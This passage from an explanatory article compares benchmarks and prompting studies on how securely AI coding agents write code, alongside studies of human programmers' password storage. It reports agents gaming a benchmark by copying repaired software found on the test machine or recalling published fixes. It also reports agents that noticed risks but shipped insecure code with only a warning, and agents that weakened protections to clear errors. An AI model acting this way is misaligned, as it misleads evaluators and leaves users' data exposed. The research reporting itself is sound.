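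In June, the company found that this had not been enough. Claude Opus 4.8 had apparently taken first place, but *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes two more ways agents had obtained the answer. Some found a repaired copy of the software elsewhere on the test machine. Many more reproduced the published fix from memory, sometimes including long comments or the official number of a vulnerability that the task had never mentioned. The review confirmed 182 cases of cheating, 137 of which involved recalling the fix from memory. The company also corrected errors in how it had counted some of the security tests.

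Opus 4.8's score for code that both works and is secure fell from 23.5% to 14.5% in Claude Code, and from 24.7% to 20.7% in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. GPT-5.5 in Cursor still had the highest score, at 24.0%.

Removing remembered answers gives a better idea of how an agent would handle new software. The agents were remembering fixes to well-known public projects, and nobody has published a fix for the running club's page. Calling these answers cheating may sound harsh, since human programmers also use what they remember, as Compagna acknowledges. A remembered fix also protects a user just as well as a new one.

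The league has since covered newer models. In September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code produced working code in 87.2% of tasks and working, secure code in 37.4%. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports 82.1% and 34.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no confirmed cheating, and puts Fable 5.1's secure score slightly lower, at 36.9%. These runs also included an instruction to follow good security practice.

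One task in the league resembles the club's open table, and only Fable 5.1 solved it. The agent had to restore a page showing the error log of Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices. In the original version, anyone on the network could read the log, which might contain sensitive data. Fable 5.1 read the surrounding code, noticed that files served in the usual way bypassed the login check, and put the log behind that check without being asked.

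### Two tests that rely on scanners

Two other security companies use automated scanners, which look for patterns of unsafe code without running the program. One of them, Veracode, gave models 80 incomplete functions for its *GenAI Code Security Report* (summer 2026), each with a comment describing what the missing part should do. Every function could be completed safely or unsafely, and the instructions did not mention security. Veracode judged the answers with a scanner that it sells.

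The models produced a safe solution in 56% of cases on average. GPT-5.5 did best, with 68%. It and Claude Opus 4.8 were among the newest models in the test. Results varied widely by type of flaw. Across all the models Veracode has tested, 83% of answers avoided SQL injection, but only 15% avoided cross-site scripting and 12% avoided log injection. In log injection, a visitor's text can create false entries in a program's records.

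Veracode says this is because a model can learn a safe way to write database commands and use it everywhere, while whether code has the other two flaws depends on where a piece of text came from. It calls this an architectural limitation of the models. The test can't establish that, because it gives the model a single function without the rest of the program. A coding agent could open the other files and find out whether the text came from a visitor.

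For *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), the security-testing consultancy IOActive used prompts that sound more like everyday requests. It gave 730 prompts with no security terms to 27 models and coding products, the newest of which ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Automated detectors gave each answer two points if it was secure, one if it was partly protected and none if it was vulnerable. The average was about 59% of the available points, although the report lists it as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8% in different places.

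Limits on repeated requests were missing from 98.8% of the 81 answers that the detectors checked for them. Ong and Vikati also found that neither agent limited failed logins. These limits are probably the best-supported example of something assistants leave out. However, Vero and colleagues point out that programmers often put such limits outside the application, for example in a hosting service, so an app without its own limit may still have one when it goes online.

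Some of IOActive's rankings are hard to believe as a measure of skill. StarCoder2, a small open model, scored 62.8%, while GPT-5.4 on its own scored 59.5%. The scoring rules don't require the code to work, and a scanner can't find flaws in a feature that a model failed to write, so a weaker model may gain points by writing less code.

Flood also repeated a set of prompts five times with 20 models, using a setting that makes their answers vary a lot. In 13.8% of the individual tests, the same model received full marks in one run and none in another. Someone who asks for an app once may get a protected or an unprotected version, and has no reason to suspect that the other was possible.

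### Why the headline rates differ

The reported share of AI-written code that is insecure ranges from under half to all of it, and much of the variation comes from differences in the tests used.

| Test | Newest models covered | What the prompt said about security | How the testers judged the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and Vikati | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Requested a login and some access rules; left the rest open | Scripted tests on the running app |
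| Vero and colleagues | OpenAI o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | Nothing in the basic version | Functional tests, then attacks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | A general reminder | Functional tests, then security tests |
| Endor Labs' league | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | A general reminder | The SusVibes tests, without credit for copied fixes |
| Veracode | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Its own scanner |
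| Flood | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Nothing | Automated detectors |

The choice of tasks can almost entirely determine the result. Veracode's models would have averaged about 85% if it had tested only SQL injection and weak encryption, and about 14% if it had tested only cross-site scripting and log injection. Both figures would be correct, but the volunteer couldn't use either to judge how likely the club's page is to be safe, because that depends on which of these problems the page could have.

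The denominator matters just as much. In SusVibes, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for about 106 of the 186 tasks. Of those 106 solutions, 22 also passed the security tests and 84 did not. The remaining 80 tasks produced code that didn't work. The same run supports several headlines:

| Statement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent delivered working, secure code | 22 of 186 tasks | 12% |
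| The agent delivered code that worked but was vulnerable | 84 of 186 tasks | 45% |
| Working code was vulnerable | 84 of 106 working solutions | 79% |
| The agent failed to deliver working, secure code | 164 of 186 tasks | 88% |

The 79% figure is the most relevant to someone who accepts an app because it works. The 88% figure is the failure rate, not the share of code that was vulnerable, because nearly half of those failures were solutions that did not work.

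Endor Labs appears to have made this mistake when it launched its league. Compagna wrote that about 83% of the code from the best agents contained vulnerabilities, which matches 100% minus the best secure score at the time, 17.3%. The agent with that score, Codex running GPT-5.4, had written working code in only 62.6% of tasks. Even so, about 72% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

Which model looks safest can also depend on whether the score covers all tasks or only working code. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote more working code than the other three models in SusVibes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro generally wrote the least. On the tasks that all four had solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro's code was secure 30.4% of the time and Claude's 18.3%. The combined score is more useful to a user who wants the best chance of getting code that is both working and secure, while the share of working code that is secure helps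 someone judge how far to trust code that already works.

Scanners and real attacks can give different results for the same program. Vero and colleagues ran a commercial scanner, Snyk Code, on 237 working programs from OpenAI's o1. It missed 64 programs that their attacks had broken. It also flagged 25 that the attacks had not broken. A manual check found that 16 of these warnings were false alarms and seven were real flaws, while the other two concerned limits on repeated requests. The attacks were more reliable in this comparison, but they found only flaws that the experts had thought to test for.

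Similarly, Ong and Vikati ran several scanners over all 12 of their finished apps. The scanners found no problems, although the researchers' own tests had shown that none of the apps limited failed logins.

The way a tester words the request can also determine the result. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, collected nine short office scripts from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, and reported that every one contained exploitable vulnerabilities. They had asked Claude Code to review each script for common vulnerabilities and list no more than five. It listed five for every script, 45 in total, so readers can't use the counts to tell a risky script from a fairly safe one. Some of the flaws may well be serious, but one of the 17 distinct problems on the final list was unused code.

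### Newer models

Until the summer of 2026, most published results suggested that models were getting better at writing working code but not much better at writing secure code. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reported an average security pass rate of 55%, about the same as two years earlier, although GPT-5 models with extended reasoning reached 70–72%. The company's summer average was one point higher. In April, Compagna wrote that agents were "not getting better at writing code that is safe".

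The league's later results no longer fit that description. The table shows the scores for successive Anthropic models in Claude Code, with copied fixes removed. The last column is the number of secure solutions divided by the number of working ones.

| Model in Claude Code | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
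| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The last column shows that newer models don't pass more security tests only because more of their code works. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 wrote working code equally often, but the secure share more than doubled. Endor Labs changed its checks for cheating during the year, so small differences between rows may mean little, but that change is unlikely to explain a rise from 12% to 43%. The scores probably understate the improvement because Endor Labs excludes fixes the models remembered. With those included, Opus 5 would have scored 46.4%, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 41.3%.

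OpenAI's models improved less steadily. In Codex, the share of working code that was also secure was about 35% for GPT-5.4 and 36% for GPT-5.5, then fell to 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose to 42% for GPT-6 Astra. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, notes that Astra and Fable 5.1 scored within 1.4 points of each other. To Haynes, this suggests that the problem itself is hard, more than that either model is weak. Two similar scores are weak evidence for that, especially when scores had been rising so quickly.

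Veracode's flat average and the league's rising scores can both be accurate. Veracode's summer test went only as far as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which came before the league's largest gains. It also tests models alone on isolated functions, while the league lets agents read a whole project and run its tests. Fable 5.1 solved the Home Assistant task by reading how the rest of the program handled logins, which it could not have done if given only one function.

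Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56% on BaxBench when given only the plain task, well above the 37% that the best model scored in the original study. This is better evidence than the league results that models have become safer when nobody mentions security, because every run in the league included a security reminder.

### The same model in different products

Security scores vary with the product the model runs in, as do the overeager actions that Qu and colleagues counted. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had a secure score of 19.0% in Claude Code (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Fable 5*). A week later, it scored 29% in Cursor (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Fable 5, take two*). In IOActive's test, GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when Flood sent it prompts directly and 78.7% inside the Codex app, without any added security instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.9% when prompted directly and 63.4% inside Claude Code.

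The vendors' instructions may explain some of this, as may an agent's ability to run its code and notice mistakes, but the tests don't separate these causes. None of the six tests included an app builder such as Lovable or Replit, the kind of product the volunteer is most likely to use. An app builder may produce safer code than its underlying model if the company has written good instructions and set safe defaults, or less safe code if the company has tuned the product mainly to get a page online quickly.

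## Whether asking for security works, and what it costs

Asking for security can help only when a model is able to write the safe version but wasn't told to. Several research groups have tried to find out whether insecure code more often results from a missing request or a lack of ability by giving a model the same task with and without a request for security.

### Replaying 70 past mistakes

Deng and colleagues did this with 70 vulnerabilities that AI had introduced into real apps. They took the cases from their audit of apps on the public internet and repeated each one as follows:

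1. They restored the app's code to its state before the flaw appeared, or cut out the change that had caused it.
2. They asked an agent for the same feature, without revealing what a safe version would need.
3. They checked by hand whether the same flaw, or a similar one, had returned.

The baseline was a short, non-expert request to an agent running GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models in the experiment. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing, and three repeats brought the total to 1,680 runs. The table shows how often the flaw returned, overall and in the 22 cases where the original code broke a security rule that the user never stated.

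| Change from the baseline | All 70 cases | The 22 unstated rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| The request says the code should be ready for production | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| The agent has a security skill, a reusable set of instructions | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| The request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| The request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% | 24.2% |
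| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| The request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% | 36.4% |

The most effective request asked for production-ready code and did not mention security. For unstated rules, it cut the number of runs with the flaw from 16 of 66 to 4. The model was the same, so in most of those cases it could write the safe version but had not understood that the request called for it. Asking for production-ready code tells the agent that real people will use the code, which a short request for a feature leaves open. The running club's volunteer could ask for this without having heard of row-level security, and an app builder could add the phrase to every request.

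Moving from Luna to the more capable Terra reduced the overall rate by 13.8 percentage points, as much as adding the security skill did, but moving up again to Sol brought no further gain. Asking the agent to review its own work helped very little, perhaps because an agent that doesn't think of a check while writing the feature also doesn't think of it while rereading the code.

In nine of the cases, an agent had originally cleared an error by weakening a protection. The flaw returned in 13 of 27 baseline runs and in 7 of 27 runs when the request mentioned production. That is a large improvement, but the agent still weakened the protection in about a quarter of those runs.

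These percentages don't measure how often AI-built apps are unsafe. Every case was a mistake that AI had already made, and Deng and colleagues checked each run only for that mistake, so a run without it could still contain others. They also spread the cases across types of flaw, so broken unstated rules made up less than a third of the replayed cases, compared with over half of the vulnerabilities in the audit. The comparisons between rows are more useful because all eight set-ups were tested on the same 70 cases. But a difference of two or three points could be chance, since the three identical runs did not all give the same result in 22% of the combinations of case and set-up.

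### Why more detail made the code less safe

Requests with detailed technical instructions had the worst results, raising the number of runs with the flaw from 54 to 96 out of 210. The rate rose for every type of flaw in the experiment. After reading the records of the agents' work, Deng and colleagues concluded that agents follow a detailed specification more literally, which leaves them less room to use their own judgment about security. For example, an agent given a short request for a login has to work out what a login needs, but a long request that describes each step may look complete to it even if a security check is missing.

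The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately from the wording of the requests. If it is right, it weakens the case for leaving security to a written specification, because a specification that covers only features, which experienced developers are most likely to write, may do more harm than a vague one. Deng and colleagues advise users to leave out technical details they don't fully understand and to state their security requirements explicitly.

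### Noticing a risk and delivering it anyway

The flaw returned in 434 of the 1,680 runs. In 90 of those, about one in five, the agent's record showed that it had recognised the risk, but it still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning, comment or recommendation instead of a fix. The true number of such cases may be higher, because an agent can recognise a risk without writing about it.

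Neither of the two explanations fits these 90 runs well. The agent had already identified the problem, and in many cases it could probably have written the fix, but it did not treat the fix as part of finishing the job. A reminder may help here by changing what counts as finished, which is how Deng and colleagues explain the success of the production request. They suggest that the software around the model should go further and stop an agent from completing a task while a risk it has identified remains unresolved.

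Such a block would help the volunteer more than a comment in a file nobody opens. It would also take fairly little extra work in these cases, since the agent has already found the problem. It would not help in the other 344 runs, where the agent left no sign of having noticed the problem.

Reusable instructions also made no difference to flaws caused by unfinished code. Seven of the replayed flaws came from temporary code that an agent had marked for later and never finished. In one audited app, a note in the login code said to add password verification later, and until then the app signed in anyone who gave a registered e-mail address. These flaws returned in 6 of 21 runs with the security skill and 6 of 21 without it, compared with 3 of 21 when the request mentioned production.

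### General advice and named weaknesses

BaxBench, the benchmark of complete server programs, has three versions of each request. The first describes only the program, the second adds a general instruction to follow security best practices, and the third names the weaknesses the tests check. Farinha reproduces the published scores for Claude Opus 4.5, averaged over 14 web frameworks. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the first two.

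| Request | Working | Working and secure | Working but open to an attack | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86% | 56% | 30% | 65% |
| General reminder | 85% | 66% | 19% | 78% |
| Named weaknesses | 81% | 69% | 12% | 85% |

The general reminder produced most of the benefit. It raised the share of working, secure programs by ten points, while the share of working programs fell by less than two. Naming the weaknesses added another two or three points but broke more programs. BaxBench calls that version unrealistic, because a developer would have to foresee every weakness, and includes it to estimate the most that a reminder could achieve. Even with that version, about one program in eight worked but was still open to an attack.

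Zhao and colleagues found smaller gains on SusVibes, which asks agents to rebuild features that human programmers had once got wrong. Their main runs all included a general security reminder already. They then tried two stronger versions with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. In one, the agent chose the relevant weaknesses from a list before it wrote any code. In the other, they told the agent which type of weakness the task involved.

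| Addition to the general reminder | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| The agent chooses from a list of weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| The researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

When the agent chose types of weakness from the list, it produced five more secure solutions and 13 fewer working ones across 186 tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent defends better against the risks it has identified, but that this gain is partly offset because it concentrates on them so much that it misses ordinary requirements. Most tasks involved only one type of weakness, but the agent chose about seven per task and still often missed the right one.

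Naming a weakness does not fully explain how to avoid it, so the modest result for named weaknesses does not necessarily mean that the model lacked the skill. In one SusVibes task, the agent had to write a password check. A safe version takes about the same time whether or not an account exists, because a faster reply can reveal which usernames are real. The agent's check worked but returned early in some cases. Given only a general name for that weakness, the agent might not have known to keep the timing constant.

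### Giving the model a list of requirements

In October 2026, Farinha reported testing a more specific kind of help. For each task, a program searched a security manual for relevant requirements, such as validating outside input or keeping details out of error messages. The model received these requirements before it wrote the code. The program had access to the task but not the tests.

In the main BaxBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each of 28 server programs once under each set-up, with these results:

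| What the model received | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 26 of 28 | 17 of 28 | 65% |
| The task and the requirements | 21 of 28 | 18 of 28 | 86% |
| The task and the named weaknesses | 27 of 28 | 23 of 28 | 85% |

Giving the model the requirements along with the task raised the secure share of working programs from 65% to 86%, but mainly because fewer programs worked. The number that both worked and resisted every attack rose by only one. The number that worked but were vulnerable fell from nine to three, while the number that didn't work rose from two to seven.

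That hardly helps a volunteer who wants a safe page by Saturday, but it may help the runners, because a page that doesn't start can't expose their medical notes, and the volunteer will notice that it is broken.

Two further BaxBench runs used Claude Code instead of a single call to the model. In both, the share of working programs that were secure rose, but the number of programs that both worked and were secure fell slightly, from 16 to 15 with one framework and from 18 to 16 with another. On DualGauge, a benchmark of shorter Python tasks, the number of programs that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46 of 59. The number that also passed every functional test rose from 12 to 18, which could be chance. DualGauge uses an AI judge to score the results, and in two tasks the judge marked every security test as passed for code that had not run.

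The requirements also led the model to add protections that BaxBench doesn't test. In the main run, 16 of the 28 programs written with the requirements limited repeated requests or heavy use of resources. None of the programs written from the task alone or from a prompt naming weaknesses did so. Ong and Vikati's agents never limited failed logins without being asked. Farinha's count suggests that models leave out such limits largely because nobody asks for them, though it shows only that the limits were present, not that they worked.

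The study is small, with one attempt per program and one model per experiment. Farinha calculates that the main run had only about a 14% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one BaxBench reports for named weaknesses, so the results don't rule out that the requirements increase the number of working, secure programs. Farinha also wrote the manual and built the tool that searches it, and no other expert in the field has reviewed the manual's content for the study. He finalized both before he used the benchmarks, but he revised the instructions for using the tool during trial runs that included 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks.

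### When the test expects a weak password

Six programs in the main run worked without the requirements and failed with them. Two contained ordinary mistakes, such as a check that rejected every valid expression. The other four were stricter than the tests allowed, including the program that rejected a five-character password and the one that would not start with an 11-character secret.

The password failure was due more to the test than to the code. The task set no minimum length, and the official American guidance that Farinha cites recommends at least eight characters. Requiring eight would have been reasonable, but the test signed in with "pass1" and counted the program as broken for rejecting it.

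The start-up secret is harder to judge. An app can use such a secret to sign the tokens that identify its users, so a short one is a real weakness. But refusing to start is a drastic response, and whoever runs the app sees only that it has stopped working. In ordinary use, an agent could replace the secret with a longer one and carry on, but in the benchmark the test supplies the secret, so the program fails.

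Farinha reran the code from the two Claude Code experiments with longer passwords, a longer secret and card numbers that pass the standard check for typing errors. With one framework, the programs written with the requirements now led those written without them by 20 to 17, and with the other, the two sets tied at 19. He chose the new values after seeing the original results, and a lead of three programs could be chance, but the rerun shows that the test values affected the comparison.

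Outside a benchmark, the same rule can be right for one app and wrong for another. A new club page can require passwords of at least eight characters without causing problems. But if the club already has members with shorter passwords, applying the rule at sign-in will lock them out. An assistant can avoid this by applying the rule only to new passwords, but it needs context showing that the shorter ones exist.

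### Reminders that barely help

A plain request to "write secure code" has had mixed results. Flood tested six levels of guidance for IOActive, ranging from no mention of security, through that short phrase, a set of principles, and examples of safe and unsafe code, to a request for the model to review and fix its own answer. Anthropic's models gained about 5 to 7 points on IOActive's security score. OpenAI's gained about one point or less according to one summary in the report, but 3.5 points according to another part of it when the prompt included examples. Four of the five open models that IOActive ran locally did worse with guidance than without it.

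Averaged across models, code examples worked best, with a gain of 1.5 points, but adding self-review removed that gain. IOActive says short prompts were "often ineffective or counterproductive". It credits security-aware system prompts and coding products with gains of up to 25 points, but much of that comes from the product itself. The Codex app scored 78.7% without a security skill and 83.8% with one.

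Other tests on older models found similarly small effects. In *Broken by Default* (2026), a system prompt asking for security best practices reduced the average vulnerability rate across five models from 64.8% to 60.8%. Code for authentication and encryption improved a little, while mistakes in allocating memory hardly changed. In *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2026), Liu, Pan and colleagues told nine models to make browser extensions that worked "correctly and securely". Depending on the model, 18% to 50% of the extensions were still vulnerable. The researchers did not run the same tasks without that instruction, so the result does not show whether it helped.

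Security reminders are less reliable when the user has asked for something unsafe. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) reports that security prompts reduced vulnerability rates for every model tested, by 37% to 45% depending on the model. The prompts were least reliable when the requested function conflicted with secure practice, and as many as 19% of cases in those scenarios got worse. Deng and colleagues found weak evidence of the same problem in four replayed cases where the project's own instructions called for something insecure. Mentioning production did not help in these cases. The flaw returned in 3 of 12 runs, compared with 1 of 12 at baseline, though these numbers are too small to show that mentioning production made matters worse.

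### A system prompt developed by trial and error

Users won't reliably add reminders, so a vendor could put them in the system prompt. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, developed an automatic way to write one for a particular model:

1. A model writes ordinary coding tasks based on MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, and the researchers keep those that lead the target model to write code a scanner flags.
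2. A model rewords each task repeatedly. If *p* is the share of answers with a flaw for the current wording and *q* the share for a new one, the program adopts the new wording with probability *q*/*p*, or always if *q* is at least as large as *p*. A wording that causes half as many flaws therefore has an even chance of replacing the current one. This produces a large and varied collection that still tends to cause flaws.
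3. Another model reads the scanner's reports on the resulting code, revises the system prompt, and keeps the revisions that work best.

The improved prompts reduced the vulnerability rate by up to 48% on new tasks, and the code passed about as many functional tests as before. On 203 tasks adapted from developers' real sessions with coding agents, the prompts raised the rate of code that passed both functional and security checks by up to 13.5%. Finding a prompt cost about $150 per model on average, a small expense for a company that could then use the prompt for every customer.

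An ordinary request for security worked less well. When Einstein and colleagues asked for secure production code and named the relevant weaknesses, the models' answers still contained a flaw 23% of the time. The researchers had looked for tasks that cause trouble, so this is not a normal failure rate.

The experiment used the same scanner, Semgrep, to help write the prompts and to grade the results, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding patterns that Semgrep recognises, without making the code safer in other ways. The experiment also covered only Python code written in a single reply. A system prompt for the club's page would have to keep working through weeks of changes and cover database rules that a scan of one Python file doesn't check. A prompt developed for one model may not suit another, so a vendor would have to repeat the process when it changed models.

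### Building the reminder into the model

Thang and colleagues tried to make reminders unnecessary with GoodVibe, which trains a small part of a model on secure code. They also compared this training with a request to write code "in a secure manner". The table gives the average share, across six open models, of answers that their judge rated secure.

| Version | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35% | 59% |
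| Original model with the request | 52% | 75% |
| Trained model | 88% | 76% |
| Trained model with the request | 83% | 81% |

For C++, training helped far more than asking for security did. For Java, the two helped almost equally, so the advantage of training is less general than the C++ result suggests. Asking the trained model for security improved the Java score further but slightly reduced the C++ score. Results were weaker for Swift and Go, where a little over half of the answers were secure after training.

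The scores come from a small AI model that read each answer and labelled it safe or unsafe. It didn't run the code, so it could have passed a program that was safe but useless. Several of the six models also became moderately worse at coding after the training.

An example from Thang and colleagues shows how training can override a user. The request describes both a program that copies a long piece of text into a space too small for it and the buffer overflow this will cause, in which data spills into neighbouring memory. The trained model added a size check, which the researchers present as an improvement. It would be one for most programs, but a teacher demonstrating the flaw might have wanted the program as described.

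### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Farinha's main run shows a gain of 21 points in the secure share of working programs, but less than four points in the share of all programs that are both working and secure. IOActive's score doesn't require code to work. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and retested many of the techniques. Those aimed at security reduced a detector's warnings far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure.

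Reminders seem weaker in SusVibes than in BaxBench partly because every SusVibes run already included a general security reminder. BaxBench also tested prompts without one, and its larger gain came from adding it. Going from a general reminder to one that named a specific weakness added about three points in each benchmark.

Models differ in how well they use security advice. Most of the open models that IOActive ran locally did worse with guidance, while Anthropic's models improved. Size alone can't explain this, because the small open models in the GoodVibe study gained about 16 points from a single sentence of advice, though GoodVibe scored answers with an AI judge and IOActive used automated detectors. The effect also depends on what the advice covers. Detailed instructions on how to build a feature made Deng and colleagues' agents less safe, while Farinha's detailed requirements on how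 to protect it made code safer but stricter.

Timing may matter as well. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that the most consistent improvement came from showing a model a scanner's report, rather than from general security advice. A report identifies a specific problem in existing code, so the model doesn't have to infer which risks apply. Deng and colleagues' request for self-review gave the agent no such information, which may be why it helped so little.

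Extra steps also use more computing, and a simpler use of that computing might work just as well. Kadam compared 66 techniques for improving code with asking one model for several answers and keeping the best. Although 51 of them beat a single answer on their main goal, only one clearly beat the best of several, which is about what chance would produce. This result matters for methods that involve planning, reviewing and rewriting, but much less for adding a phrase such as "ready for production" to a request, which takes almost no extra computing.

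Finally, a reminder probably works best when a flaw has a standard remedy, such as hashing a password, but some flaws have none. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, with requests that never mentioned security. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, produced working and secure code for 25.1% of them. The agents almost never prevented weaknesses that depended on a policy nobody had stated. A general reminder might lead an assistant to restrict access to the members' table, but it contains no information about the deputy organiser.

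## What human programmers and users do unprompted

A lot of software written by people would also fail the security tests in BaxBench and SusVibes. If the running club had hired a student or a freelancer and asked only for a form and a list, it might have ended up with the same open table. Knowing what people do when nobody mentions security helps in deciding whether to blame an assistant for leaving out protection.

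Researchers at the University of Bonn have studied what programmers do unprompted most closely for password storage. Password storage is a good test because making it secure doesn't visibly change an app, and security experts agree that every app with passwords needs it to be secure.

### Students who stored passwords as plain text

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to write the registration code for a university social network. The code had to save each new user's details, including a password, in a database. The students had a working day and could look up anything online.

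Half of the 20 students were told that the study was about how easy Java frameworks are to use, and their instructions did not mention security. The other half were told that it was about password storage and were instructed to store the passwords securely. In each half, five students used Spring, a framework with a ready-made tool for hashing passwords, and the other five used a framework without one and had to write or find that code themselves.

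None of the ten students given ordinary instructions protected the passwords. Seven of the ten given the security instruction hashed them, and four of those seven met the researchers' standard for good industry practice, using a random salt and a slow hash function. One student who had ignored the instruction gave laziness as the reason.

Eight of the ten unprompted students said in interviews that the task hadn't required secure storage, or that they hadn't known it did. Lack of knowledge was rarely the reason, since nine of the ten had at least a basic understanding of hashing. In a trial run, some students went back and added secure storage after seeing questions about it in the closing survey. This is the human equivalent of a specification failure, because the students were able to implement secure storage but didn't think anyone wanted it.

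The ready-made tool helped only students who were looking for one. One student who could not correctly explain hashing or salting still earned one of the top security scores by using it, although his registration code did not fully work. None of the five unprompted students working with Spring used the tool. The researchers had looked for a popular framework that protected passwords by default and found none.

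Almost all the students said they would have done better work for a company. Some expected a supervisor or a security expert to ask for it. One said that medical data would bring "other requirements", which suggests that a form with medical notes might have prompted more care than a social network did.

A follow-up study, *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018), enlarged the sample to 40. Only two of the 20 students given ordinary instructions tried to store the passwords securely, and both gave up.

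### Freelancers who thought the job was real

Of the 28 students who did not store passwords securely, 15 said they would have stored them securely for a real employer. To find out whether paid programmers behave differently, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired freelancers online to finish the registration page of a site for sharing sports photos. The final sample had 43 freelancers, only one of whom suspected that the job was part of a study.

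About half of the job descriptions asked for secure password storage. The table shows how many people in each experiment delivered it. For the 2019 study, it counts only the freelancers' first submissions.

| Who wrote the code | Security not requested | Security requested |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2017–2018 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers who believed the job was real, 2019 | 4 of 22 | 13 of 21 |
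| Freelancers who knew it was a study, 2020 | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

The last row comes from *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020), which recruited freelancers openly. The result was similar, so the students' behaviour was probably not just a side effect of being in a study.

These figures overstate how securely the programmers stored passwords, because the 2019 study counted any hash as secure, even unsalted MD5, a fast and long outdated function. By the stricter standard that Naiakshina and colleagues had used in 2017, only 2 of the 22 freelancers who weren't asked for secure storage provided it, and only 5 of the 21 who were asked. Eight freelancers relied on Base64, and one of them said the result was "very tough to decrypt", but Base64 just rewrites text in different characters and anyone can reverse it.

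Many freelancers thought it was up to the client to ask for security. The paper takes its title from a freelancer's offer to store the password in encrypted form "if you want", although his instructions had already asked for secure storage.

According to Naiakshina's thesis, *Don't Blame Developers!*, 36 developers employed by companies submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose stronger settings than either the students or the freelancers. Asking for security still had a significant effect in every group.

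Even when asked to store login details securely, only 162 of 307 GitHub users did so in an earlier experiment by Acar and colleagues, which Naiakshina and colleagues cite. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) examined developers' reasons for their choices and found that they mistakenly believed they were following best practice.

Current coding agents compare well with these students and freelancers, at least on this one protection. Claude Code and Codex chose a slow, suitable hash function in all 12 of Ong and Vikati's sessions, although no request mentioned hashing. The tasks differed, and 12 runs of two products are not equivalent to 12 separate programmers, but the gap between 12 of 12 and 2 of 22 is too large to dismiss.

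### Sending the work back

In a study by Naiakshina and colleagues, 18 freelancers handed in code that stored passwords as plain text. The researchers, acting as the client, pointed this out and asked for secure storage. Twelve freelancers then hashed the passwords, three used Base64, and three used encryption that anyone with the key could undo. One freelancer called the change "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes. Only four of the 18 ended up using both a salt and a slow hash function.

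The request partly worked because the researchers had looked in the database. The volunteer would not have looked, or known that MD5 was a poor choice. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) note in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* that clients without a technical background rarely ask for security. Still, a client who later learns of a flaw can complain to the programmer, withhold further work, or pay someone else to check the code.

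Some freelancers also treated security as extra paid work, and one asked for another €20 to add it. At €100, 12 of 18 freelancers accepted the job when the description didn't mention security, but only 11 of 31 did when it asked for secure storage. The extra work is hardly a reason for a coding assistant to leave security out, since it can write a few lines of hashing code in seconds.

An assistant's mistakes can also affect more apps than a single programmer's. A freelancer who forgets to hash passwords harms the users of a few sites, and another freelancer may make a different mistake. Assistants are more uniform. Neither of Ong and Vikati's agents limited failed logins in any session, so the same gap probably exists in many apps that these products have built. Lovable reported 100,000 new apps a day. At that rate, a flaw in 1% of apps would affect 1,000 new apps a day, though many would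 hold no private data.

A mistake that an AI model makes consistently is easier to correct, because the vendor can change the system prompt once, while freelancers have to learn one by one. In the Bonn experiments, many freelancers still used methods that had been out of date for years.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

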